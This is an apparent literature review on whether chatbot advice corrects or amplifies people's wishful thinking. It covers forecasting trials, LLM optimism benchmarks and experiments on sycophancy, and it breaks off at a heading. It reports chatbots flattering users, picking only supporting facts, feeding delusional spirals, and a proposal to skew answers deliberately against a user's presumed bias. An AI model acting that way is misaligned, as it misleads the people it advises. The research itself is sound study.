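In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). The numbers included the price of a dollar in roubles, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the number of commercial flights on New Year's Eve. The most accurate forecasters had a chance of winning $100. The analysis covers 991 people.

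Every participant had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It was supposed to start from how often similar things had happened, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened. The control group used an older, much weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

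The table shows how far people's forecasts were from the truth, in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Careful GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The careful assistant's users had 24% less error than the control group and the overconfident assistant's users had 28% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The similar results are surprising because, when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the careful one was closer to the truth on every question. The overconfident one overestimated the number of migrants by 471%.

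One question, about bitcoin's hash rate, accounts for much of the puzzle. The hash rate measures the computing power on the bitcoin network, but many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast among the overconfident assistant's users was about 100,000 times higher, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the data, but the apparent confusion is a good reason to drop it.

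Even then, the low-quality assistant improved people's forecasts. Few people know roughly how many AI papers researchers post online in a month, so even a bad estimate can put them in the right range. An assistant with a strong bias can therefore still improve people's scores because it knows more than they do. An assistant that overestimated the chances of whatever people hoped for could do the same, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the advice was unbiased.

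We can't tell from the trial whether either assistant reduced wishful thinking. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't measure what participants wanted to happen, and most people have no stake in the number of flights on New Year's Eve. They also measured how far each forecast was from the correct answer, but not whether it was too high or too low. Every group had a chatbot of some kind, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done without one, though the researchers think it unlikely that the assistants did more harm than good.

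### AI forecasters on their own

The trial is mainly of historical interest, because models have since become much better forecasters. In a tournament before the trial, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than uninformed guessing.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, likewise found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. (That comparison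 is less direct, because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from those.)

The best AI systems now forecast better than almost anyone who might ask them for advice. But in forecasting contests, the system gets a neutrally worded question and submits its own answer. The leading system on ForecastBench splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A bakery owner who tells a chatbot why she is sure her business will survive, then asks whether it will, probably gets an answer produced by a much simpler method. She then has to decide how much to believe it.

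### Using a model to check a guess

Someone with a strong hope usually has a forecast in mind before asking a model. A small pilot study suggests that starting with a forecast in mind may be a bad way to use one. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports on people who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts on live questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the models working alone averaged 0.055 (lower is better).

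Ming grouped the 42 people with AI by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer averaged 0.104. Nine who went back and forth with the model, questioning its reasoning and adding their own, averaged 0.038. The other nine, who used it to check a guess they had already made, averaged 0.317. Answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.25.

The last result fits the worry that people use a chatbot to confirm what they already think, but the evidence is weak. Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working, and the nine who did best also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking than the other AI users. The people who checked their guesses might have forecast badly anyway. Participants also worked in teams, so the nine people's scores aren't independent. Ming presents the study as a source of hypotheses for a larger trial.

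A larger experiment found that advice can improve people's answers while making them too sure of those answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate the probability that they were right. Before seeing any advice, people overestimated their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Some then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own.

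Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 points if they also saw how confident the model was. Showing the model's confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy, so it mostly made people more confident. The models were far more overconfident than people.

These effects occurred only among people who had been relatively unsure of their own answers. Those with above-median confidence became neither more accurate nor more overconfident. Nobody was hoping for a particular answer to a reasoning question, so the experiment doesn't measure wishful thinking. But if a strong hope makes someone confident, even good advice may not influence her.

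### Executives and the price of Nvidia

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which consulting a chatbot made forecasts worse. About 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. The price had risen steeply, and each participant privately forecast what it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to ask ChatGPT about the stock or to discuss it in small groups, and everyone forecast again.

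*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who asked ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved significantly more accurate.

The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, while the discussion groups became less likely to. Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat decimals as a sign of overconfidence. That seems doubtful here, because a chatbot that applies a growth rate to a price will produce decimals, and someone who copies them may be unsure of the result.

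The result for accuracy has a bigger weakness. Every forecast concerned the same stock in the same month, so one price decided which group had done better. An advisor that adds $5 to everyone's forecast could make them more or less accurate, depending on where that price ends up. The finding that ChatGPT users became more optimistic is therefore more reliable than the finding that it made them worse forecasters. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one stock, in a controlled setting, with a version of ChatGPT that had no live market data. A current chatbot can usually look up the latest news, which may make its advice more cautious or give it more good news to repeat.

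The study also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone. The two groups' revisions differed by $7.31, and some of that difference came from colleagues calming each other down. The researchers suggest that executives may hold back in front of their peers to avoid looking naive. Executives using a chatbot don't have that reason to hold back.

The experiment is more relevant to wishful thinking than the six questions about flights and migrants, since many investors would like Nvidia to rise. But the changes are averages over all participants, including people with nothing to gain from a rise. If ChatGPT raised the forecasts of shareholders and non-shareholders equally, it made both groups more optimistic without increasing the preference gap.

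### Optimistic forecasts of stock returns

ChatGPT may have raised the executives' forecasts by agreeing with them, or it may have been optimistic about the stock regardless of who asked. Only the first is sycophancy, which depends on what the user thinks or wants.

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested for the second fault by asking GPT-4o for forecasts in fresh sessions, with no earlier conversation to suggest what the user wanted to hear. They randomly picked 500 combinations of a stock and a month from 1926 to 2023. For each, they gave the model ten years of monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return.

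GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%. The average in the data it had just received was 1.38%, and the stocks actually returned 1.12%. At 2.0% a month, $100 becomes $127 after a year, compared with $114 at 1.12%. The average forecast was too high partly because the model avoided forecasting losses, but its higher forecasts were also too high.

GPT-4o also gave a range for each return that should have contained the result 80% of the time, but it did so 69% of the time. A range taken directly from the stock's past returns would have done so 78% of the time. Returns were above GPT-4o's range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time. Its forecasts were too high for the typical stock and too low for the few that soared, so a model can be optimistic in one respect and pessimistic in another on the same task.

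A second test fits what happened with Nvidia. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the stocks from 1,283 past contests, in which people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. The model was given 12 weeks of returns but no company names. It ranked recent winners highly, but stocks in these contests tended to reverse direction from one week to the next, so its rankings tended to be backwards. People made the same mistake, though they gave more weight to recent losses and GPT-4o gave more to recent gains. A model with this bias would make optimistic forecasts for any stock that had just risen steeply.

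Asking GPT-4o to be careful did not eliminate its tendency to follow trends. The best prompt, which had the model first reflect on well-known research into this mistake, reduced the tendency by about 30%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk Green gave in January 2026, adds that pointing the model to research on investors' optimism did little to lower its forecasts. In similar tests with the overall stock market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older models like GPT-4o, followed trends in much the same way.

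A model's forecasts can be less optimistic than a person's. In *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts' optimistic biases?*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's forecasts for the 300 companies in a major Chinese share index with human analysts' forecasts and the actual results. They concluded that ChatGPT could correct the analysts' optimism. Whether an advisor makes someone more optimistic depends on how optimistic that person already was.

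### Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

Forecasts of stock returns can be checked against what happened, but most hopes that people bring to a chatbot can't, at least not yet. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried to measure optimism without known outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. For each, they asked a model for the chance of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the chance of the corresponding bad outcome. The two answers should add up to 100%.

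Their score, called Skew, is the stated chance of success minus the chance of success implied by the other answer:

Skew = success − (100 − failure)

If a model gives a student a 60% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of failing, the second answer implies a 50% chance of passing. The Skew is then +10. Cho and Koshiyama count a positive Skew as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. They asked 16 models each question several times and averaged the scores over all the scenarios.

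| Laboratory | Average Skew of each model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6; GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1; GPT-5.4 +10.0; GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2; Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2; Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1; Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
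| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1; Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1; Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 models have a positive Skew, and Anthropic's two larger models have a negative one. When a scenario stated the true chance, for example that a school accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated it correctly and the Skew disappeared. The inconsistency arises when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

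Skew is a poor measure of optimism. The formula simplifies to success plus failure minus 100, so a higher estimate of failure raises Skew as much as a higher estimate of success. A model that gives a 40% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure has a Skew of +10 and counts as optimistic, even though it rates failure as much more likely. The paper's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15 and counts as pessimistic. A model that gave every venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would have a Skew of 0 and count as neither.

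The Skew score does detect whether a model gives too much or too little probability to whatever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this when they look at the success and failure estimates separately. GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at about 57% on average and the chance of failure at about 56%, which they describe as inflating both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 43% and 49%. If we scale each pair of averages to add up to 100%, GPT-5.4-mini's chance of success is slightly over 50% and Sonnet's is about 47%. The two models are 21 points apart on Skew but only three or four apart on this fairer comparison.

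Cho and Koshiyama also argue that Sonnet's estimates of failure are nearly accurate and its estimates of success are too low. But they compare both with 50%, and the invented scenarios have no known probabilities, so Sonnet's estimates may be too pessimistic or about right.

The inconsistency still matters to users because most people ask only one of the two questions. A hopeful founder who asks GPT-5.4-mini how likely her firm is to succeed would get an answer of 57% on an average scenario. If her anxious husband asks how likely it is to fail, he would get 56%, which implies a 44% chance of success. The model could therefore encourage both her hope and his fear without any information about either of them.

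Some of the differences between laboratories seem to come from training. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Skew fell in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four of Meta's Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. They don't know which part of the training caused these changes, but the results suggest that developers could change these tendencies, perhaps by rewarding probabilities according to a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Telling a model to correct for optimism had less effect; with GPT-5.4, a warning lowered the average estimate by 3.6 points.

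Cho and Koshiyama ruled out sycophancy because changing the subject of the scenario between "a person", "you" and "your friend" made almost no difference. But none of these versions included a user who said what they hoped for. In a test more relevant to hopeful users, they added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, such as a founder's ten years in the industry or her lack of startup experience. This made a total difference of about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Sonnet. A model should respond to such facts, but a hopeful user decides which ones to mention, and that decision could easily change the answer more than their choice of model.

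### How an advisor's optimism combines with the user's hope

An invented example shows how an advisor's own bias affects a hopeful forecast. Suppose a bakery has a 50% chance of surviving for three years. The owner wants it to survive and puts the chance at 70%. Her accountant, who has no preference, says 50%, and a rival who wants the premises says 30%. Each asks a chatbot, then revises their estimate to halfway between their own and the chatbot's.

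| | Before advice | Optimistic chatbot (60%) | Accurate chatbot (50%) | Pessimistic chatbot (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 70% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Accountant | 50% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Rival | 30% | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| Preference gap, owner minus rival | 40 points | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

All three chatbots halve the preference gap because each gives everyone the same number, so readers can't tell from the gap that two of the chatbots are biased. A sycophantic chatbot would instead give the owner a higher number than it gives the rival.

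Suppose a business owner is too optimistic, her accountant is right, and an optimistic chatbot's forecast falls between theirs. The chatbot brings the owner closer to the truth, though not as close as an accurate chatbot would, and it misleads the accountant. This may be why one model could correct Chinese analysts' optimism while another made executives more optimistic.

The owner might instead reason that a chatbot has no stake in her bakery, so its 60% is fresh evidence that she is right, rather than a reason to split the difference. If she started from even odds and treats the chatbot's opinion as independent of her own, she can use Bayes's rule to multiply the odds. Her 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and the chatbot's 60% is odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying them gives 7 to 2, or about 78%, so she becomes more optimistic after hearing an estimate lower than her own. This would be a mistake if the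 chatbot's estimate rested on the favourable facts she had given it, because she would be counting them twice.

The pessimistic chatbot helps the owner the most of the three. She ends up at exactly 50%, the true chance, whether she averages the two estimates or multiplies their odds. This happens only because the chatbot's 30% was as far from the truth as her own estimate, in the opposite direction. The accountant ends up too gloomy, and the rival hears his own wishful forecast repeated. If the owner later finds a better site with an 80% chance of success and judges it correctly, a chatbot that again answers 20 points too low will bring her down to 70% if she averages.

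A developer could try to produce this cancellation on purpose. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompting a model to make an estimate, predict whether human forecasts are too high or too low, and adjust its own answer in the opposite direction. For the bakery, the model might start at 50%, predict that the owner is 20 points too high, and answer 30%. That makes sense if someone will average the two forecasts, but people who simply adopt the model's answer, as most of the AI users in Ming's pilot did, would end up 20 points too low.

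## Why the experiments disagree, and whether users discount flattery

Researchers on both sides agree that chatbots tend to side with the user, and that making a chatbot more agreeable pushes people toward what they already thought. More agreeable chatbots had this effect in the experiments on quarrels and politics, and they removed most of the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks. The researchers disagree about whether people who consult an ordinary chatbot end up worse off than if they hadn't.

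The answer depends partly on what those people would have done instead, and on whether they allow for the chatbot's bias, as most of us do when a shop assistant says a coat suits us.

### How the experiments differ

| Experiment | Compared with | Chatbot | Checkable answer? | Did people want it? | Contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Default and instructed | Yes | No | About 5 minutes | Belief |
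| Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | A critical chatbot | Instructed | No | Probably | 8 rounds | Belief, intentions |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | A chat about pets | Default and instructed | No | Unclear | One short chat | Attitude |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest experiment | Neutral and challenging chatbots | Instructed | No | Probably | 12 chats in 3 weeks | Certainty, intentions |
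| Conlon and Schwardmann | No advice | Default and instructed | In 7 of 30 tasks | Rarely | About 3 minutes | Choice, confidence |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | An unrelated chat | Instructed to argue against the user | Mostly | Unclear | About 8 minutes | Belief |
| Ross and colleagues, second experiment | A vocabulary task | Instructed to correct, or only to engage | Yes | Unclear | One reply or several | Belief |
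| Schoenegger and colleagues | A weak chatbot | Instructed | Yes | No | One session | Forecast |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Three of these experiments compared people who got no relevant advice with people who used a chatbot that had no instructions to agree or disagree, and none found that the average user moved significantly further in the direction they had started. Rathje and colleagues found no significant effect on how extreme attitudes were, and Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence. In Ross's experiment, the average belief barely moved, although more people became entrenched.

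Batista and Griffiths's result is compatible with this, since they had no group without a chatbot. Their default chatbot may have helped people slightly compared with having no chatbot, and still left them far behind those who saw random examples.

Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure, even within one experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by about a fifth but had no clear effect on the gap in confidence about which side was right. If they had measured only confidence, they would have found little evidence of correction.

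Whether an answer can be checked seems to matter less. Convergence was 0.18 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer and 0.13 in the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But participants couldn't test an answer while they were chatting, and checkability may matter more when someone can try the advice and see it fail.

No experimenter in these studies gave people a reason to hope for one answer and then measured how advice affected their belief in it. The longest experiment lasted three weeks, and its chatbots had been given instructions. We therefore don't know how months of using a default chatbot would affect a cherished belief.

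### Subtracting the expected flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a small mathematical model of users who discount flattery. Two people have different best guesses about some quantity, one high and one low. The chatbot's own estimate is the true value plus random error. It balances accuracy against pleasing the user, so it reports its estimate plus β to the person with the high guess and its estimate minus β to the other.

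Each user expects flattery of size b. She subtracts it from the message (or adds it back, if her guess was low), then takes a weighted average of the result and her own guess. If w is the weight she puts on the chatbot:

change in the gap = w × [2(β − b) − original gap]

When a user expects exactly the flattery she gets, β − b is zero and the gap shrinks just as it would with an unbiased advisor. The weight w is larger when the user is unsure of her own guess, and smaller when the chatbot makes large errors or its flattery is hard to predict.

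For example, two partners are guessing how many customers a second café would draw each day. One guesses 120, the other guesses 80, and the chatbot estimates 100. Each partner gives the chatbot's estimate the same weight as their own guess.

| Actual flattery | Expected flattery | What the optimist hears, then concludes | What the pessimist hears, then concludes | Gap (40 before advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
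| 10 | 10 | 110, then 110 | 90, then 90 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 110, then 115 | 90, then 85 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 130, then 120 | 70, then 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 140, then 125 | 60, then 75 | 50 |

The row with 30 units of flattery resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot, whose users made about the same choices as people without advice. In the model, this happens because the chatbot flattered users more than they were used to.

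But convergence is weak evidence of discounting. In the model, partners who expect no flattery still move closer together when the chatbot flatters them by 10, because the optimist hears 110, which is lower than her own guess. This happens whenever the flattery is less than half the original gap. A real chatbot can have a similar effect by endorsing a moderate version of the user's plan, as the default chatbot did with the participant who leaned toward many counting jobs.

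The model also assumes that flattery shifts the message without removing information. A user can correct an estimate she knows is ten customers too high, but she can't recover facts the chatbot left out. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer checkable facts than the default one, and it was right less often in tasks that had a correct answer. Convergence would therefore have weakened even among users who discounted the flattery perfectly, because the chatbot gave them less information.

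### Suspecting flattery without knowing how much

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, are less optimistic about users discounting flattery. They simulated one user who trusts the chatbot completely and another who suspects flattery. The second user starts by treating every rate of flattery from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and after each reply she revises her view of both the question and the chatbot.

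If she knew the rate, she should give less weight to agreement and more to disagreement than a trusting user would. The chatbot that must report one of two true facts always picks one that supports her view if it can. If she says a vaccine is dangerous, she will hear a supporting fact 84% of the time when she is right and 64% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement should therefore multiply her odds by 84/64, or about 1.3, where a trusting user would multiply them by 1.5. A fact against her view should divide her odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because the chatbot reports one only when both facts go against her.

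The suspicious user has to guess how often the chatbot flatters her, so she can mistake an early run of flattery for honest evidence. When a chatbot that invents support flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, she reached false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk of false certainty fell because constant agreement showed her that the chatbot was flattering her.

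A chatbot restricted to true facts misled the wary user more than one that could make things up, the reverse of what happened to the trusting user. Her false certainty was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot once the truthful chatbot flattered her in 20% of rounds, and it kept rising with the rate of flattery. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions are.

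Still, she is far safer than the trusting user. Her assumptions about the possible chatbots are correct, so when she becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most one time in a hundred. This means at most about 1% of such users can become falsely certain, averaged over all the rates of flattery they consider possible, though the figure can be higher at a particular rate. Half of the trusting users became falsely certain when the chatbot flattered them in every round. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

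The two models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate the change in the average gap, while Chandra and colleagues count rare disasters. Advice could easily narrow the average gap and still lead a few people badly astray. Conlon and Schwardmann also assume that users already know how much chatbots flatter on average and receive one message, whereas Chandra and colleagues' user starts with no idea how much the chatbot flatters and talks to it for a hundred rounds, with each reply influencing what she says next.

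### Advice that follows the user's hopes

In both models, the chatbot flatters the user's stated views. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. The AI has better information than the user about a fact that matters to her, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels.

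Users who understand this can filter out the predictable political slant, but they still learn less than they would from a neutral adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. An adviser who calls every budget from the user's party "sound" tells her almost nothing about the budgets, even if she understands his motives. Users' greater sophistication can make the AI's messages worse while improving how they interpret them. Users who underestimate the slant mistake it for information and become more polarised.

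Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters most when a person's hopes and beliefs differ, and least when they coincide. This is the opposite of the usual worry about echo chambers. For example, if a voter would love a tax cut to pay for itself and already believes it will, flattery repeats what she thinks, whereas a voter with the same hope who doubts it could be led to give up a sensible doubt.

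If they are right, flattery could look like correction in experiments that record only leanings. The doubting voter leans toward "it won't pay for itself". A chatbot that plays to her hopes moves her away from that leaning, and an experimenter would count this as correction. This probably doesn't explain Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because their opening messages told the chatbot which way people leaned, not what they hoped for. But it could easily happen when users reveal their hopes.

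### Whether people notice flattery

People can recognise strong sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The two sets of ratings differed by 2.3 standard deviations, so the typical rating of a high-sycophancy chatbot was above about 99% of the ratings of the low-sycophancy chatbots. The difference was large for uncritical agreement and fawning but only about half a standard deviation for excitement.

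Without such a prompt, people often mistake agreement for fairness. Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments on imagined conflicts, agreement had a larger effect on people who rated the advisor as more objective. They gave those ratings after reading the verdict, though, so some may have called the advisor objective because it had convinced them. Hedrih reports that Rathje and colleagues also conclude that people show a "blindness to sycophantic AI".

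Noticing flattery doesn't always make people resist it. Chandra and colleagues recount that Eugene Torres, the accountant who thought he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, another user who fell into a delusion, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. Other users like being flattered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users and found serious concern about sycophancy in 9.5% of them and positive feelings about it, or about related behaviour, in 10%. Only 1.3% reported that it had damaged their trust. People who post about sycophancy are unlikely to be typical users, but their reactions show that some people feel supported by behaviour that others take as a warning sign.

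The most direct test comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another group's banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

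Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model correct for flattery. If real users did the same, the warnings should also have made them feel less in the right. That feeling fell by only 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, and people were no more willing to make amends.

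The warnings may still have had some effect, since the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations. But the difference between agreement and criticism in Cheng's live chats was roughly 0.6, so even a reduction that large would leave most of it in place. The participants' loss of trust suggests that they learned something new from the warnings and hadn't already discounted the flattery. They may not have known how to use what they learned, because even if they knew the chatbot might be flattering them, they still wouldn't know what an honest listener would have said about the quarrel.

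### Advice about a donation

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared how people see advice from an AI and from another person, and tested whether either changes their decisions. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

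People rated the AI advisors as more sycophantic than the human ones, by 0.63 standard deviations, and as more trustworthy, by 0.92. The chat logs support the sycophancy rating, because 87% of the AI advisors affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human ones. With both kinds of advisor, people who perceived more sycophancy tended to consider the advisor less manipulative.

The questions don't establish that people trusted an advisor they knew to be a flatterer, though it looks that way. Participants reported whether the advice matched their initial opinion and whether the advisor had reassured them, but not whether the agreement was deserved. A participant could answer yes to both questions and think the AI had agreed because the plan was good. The AI also offered more facts and wrote about eight times as many words, which may explain some of the trust.

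Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human. The main results held among those who did.

Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that people discounted the AI's advice. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real drop of several pounds. The average could also stay the same if generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish.

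The AI's suggestions also help explain the small differences. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. The model seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to, so it had little influence for users to discount.

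### Frequent and infrequent users

If people learn to discount flattery, more experienced chatbot users should be better at it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly with 481 who used it less. The default chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.26 standard deviations among the frequent users and by 0.10 among the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that inexperienced users underestimate how much a chatbot flatters.

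The results for the more sycophantic chatbot don't fit this explanation well. In the model, people who underestimate flattery should converge less whichever chatbot they use, and the reduction should be the same for both chatbots. But with the more sycophantic one, the gap narrowed by 0.03 in both groups.

Frequent users may instead give the chatbot's advice more weight, which would fit both results. In the formula, a larger w increases convergence with the default chatbot but makes almost no difference with the more sycophantic one, because the amount w multiplies is then close to zero. Frequent users also rated the conversations considerably more useful, as one would expect if they gave the advice more weight. But the estimates are rough, so the mismatch with Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation may be due to chance.

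Another comparison favours their view. Even with the more sycophantic chatbot, choices converged by 0.11 standard deviations among people who use AI for personal advice, but not among everyone else. Perhaps these users have learned to expect sympathy from a chatbot and discount it. But this was one of several comparisons between kinds of user, and people who seek personal advice from AI may differ from others in many ways.

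Conlon and Schwardmann report no measure of how much flattery their participants expected, so we can only guess whether participants discounted it. An experimenter could test this by asking people, before they see the chatbot's reply, what it would tell someone who leaned the other way. People who expect the chatbot to give everyone the same answer have no reason to discount its reply as flattery.

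## Whether people choose the advisor that agrees with them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers assigned each person a chatbot. Outside experiments, someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask another one. An advisor that corrects wishful thinking does little good if hopeful people leave it for one that agrees with them, or if companies compete by making their chatbots more agreeable.

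### Ratings after agreement and after criticism

In the live chats about real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues assigned participants to either an agreeable or a critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, those with the agreeable one rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to return with similar questions. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, by a little over 0.4 points each. All these differences were larger in the imagined conflicts.

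Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it brings users back. But their participants only said they intended to return, and the alternative was a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as unjustified, which few companies would sell. The ratings show that people prefer agreement to disapproval, but not whether they prefer it to ordinary advice.

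In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report that participants in experiments on political attitudes consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so someone who wants an impartial advisor could end up with a flatterer. Cheng's participants, by contrast, rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, according to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*.

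### Does agreement look like competence?

People might prefer an advisor who agrees with them for a sensible reason. If someone has good grounds for an opinion, an advisor who shares it is more likely to know the subject. Economists have used this argument to explain why experts tell clients what the clients already believe.

Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested whether people choose the advisor that agrees with them in a laboratory in Toulouse with 307 participants. In one version, a computer drew a ball from a jar of seven green balls and three blue ones, and the participant guessed its colour. A robot gave free advice. The robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The participant then guessed the colour of a second draw, and could buy the same robot's advice for 5 points. A correct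 guess earned 500 points.

A perfect robot says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. Hearing "green" should therefore raise the probability that the robot is perfect from 50% to 58%, and hearing "blue" should lower it to 38%. After "green", the robot's next answer has a 79% chance of being right, which is well worth 5 points. After "blue" the chance is about 69%, slightly worse than ignoring the robot and guessing green.

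Participants bought the second piece of advice equally often in both cases, and when they could name their own price, they offered about the same amount. Roughly half did not change their opinion of the robot. Many followed simpler rules, such as always buying advice, never buying it, or repeating their choice from the last round if it had won.

This is evidence against the idea that people buy advice that agrees with them because they take agreement as a sign of competence. But the participants had no reason to prefer green, and the "opinion" that the robot confirmed was a fact about the jar. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice higher when it matched their own view of the best investment strategy. The results may differ because agreement matters more when the opinion is one's own, or because Schoar and Sun collected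 ratings while the Toulouse participants had to pay.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

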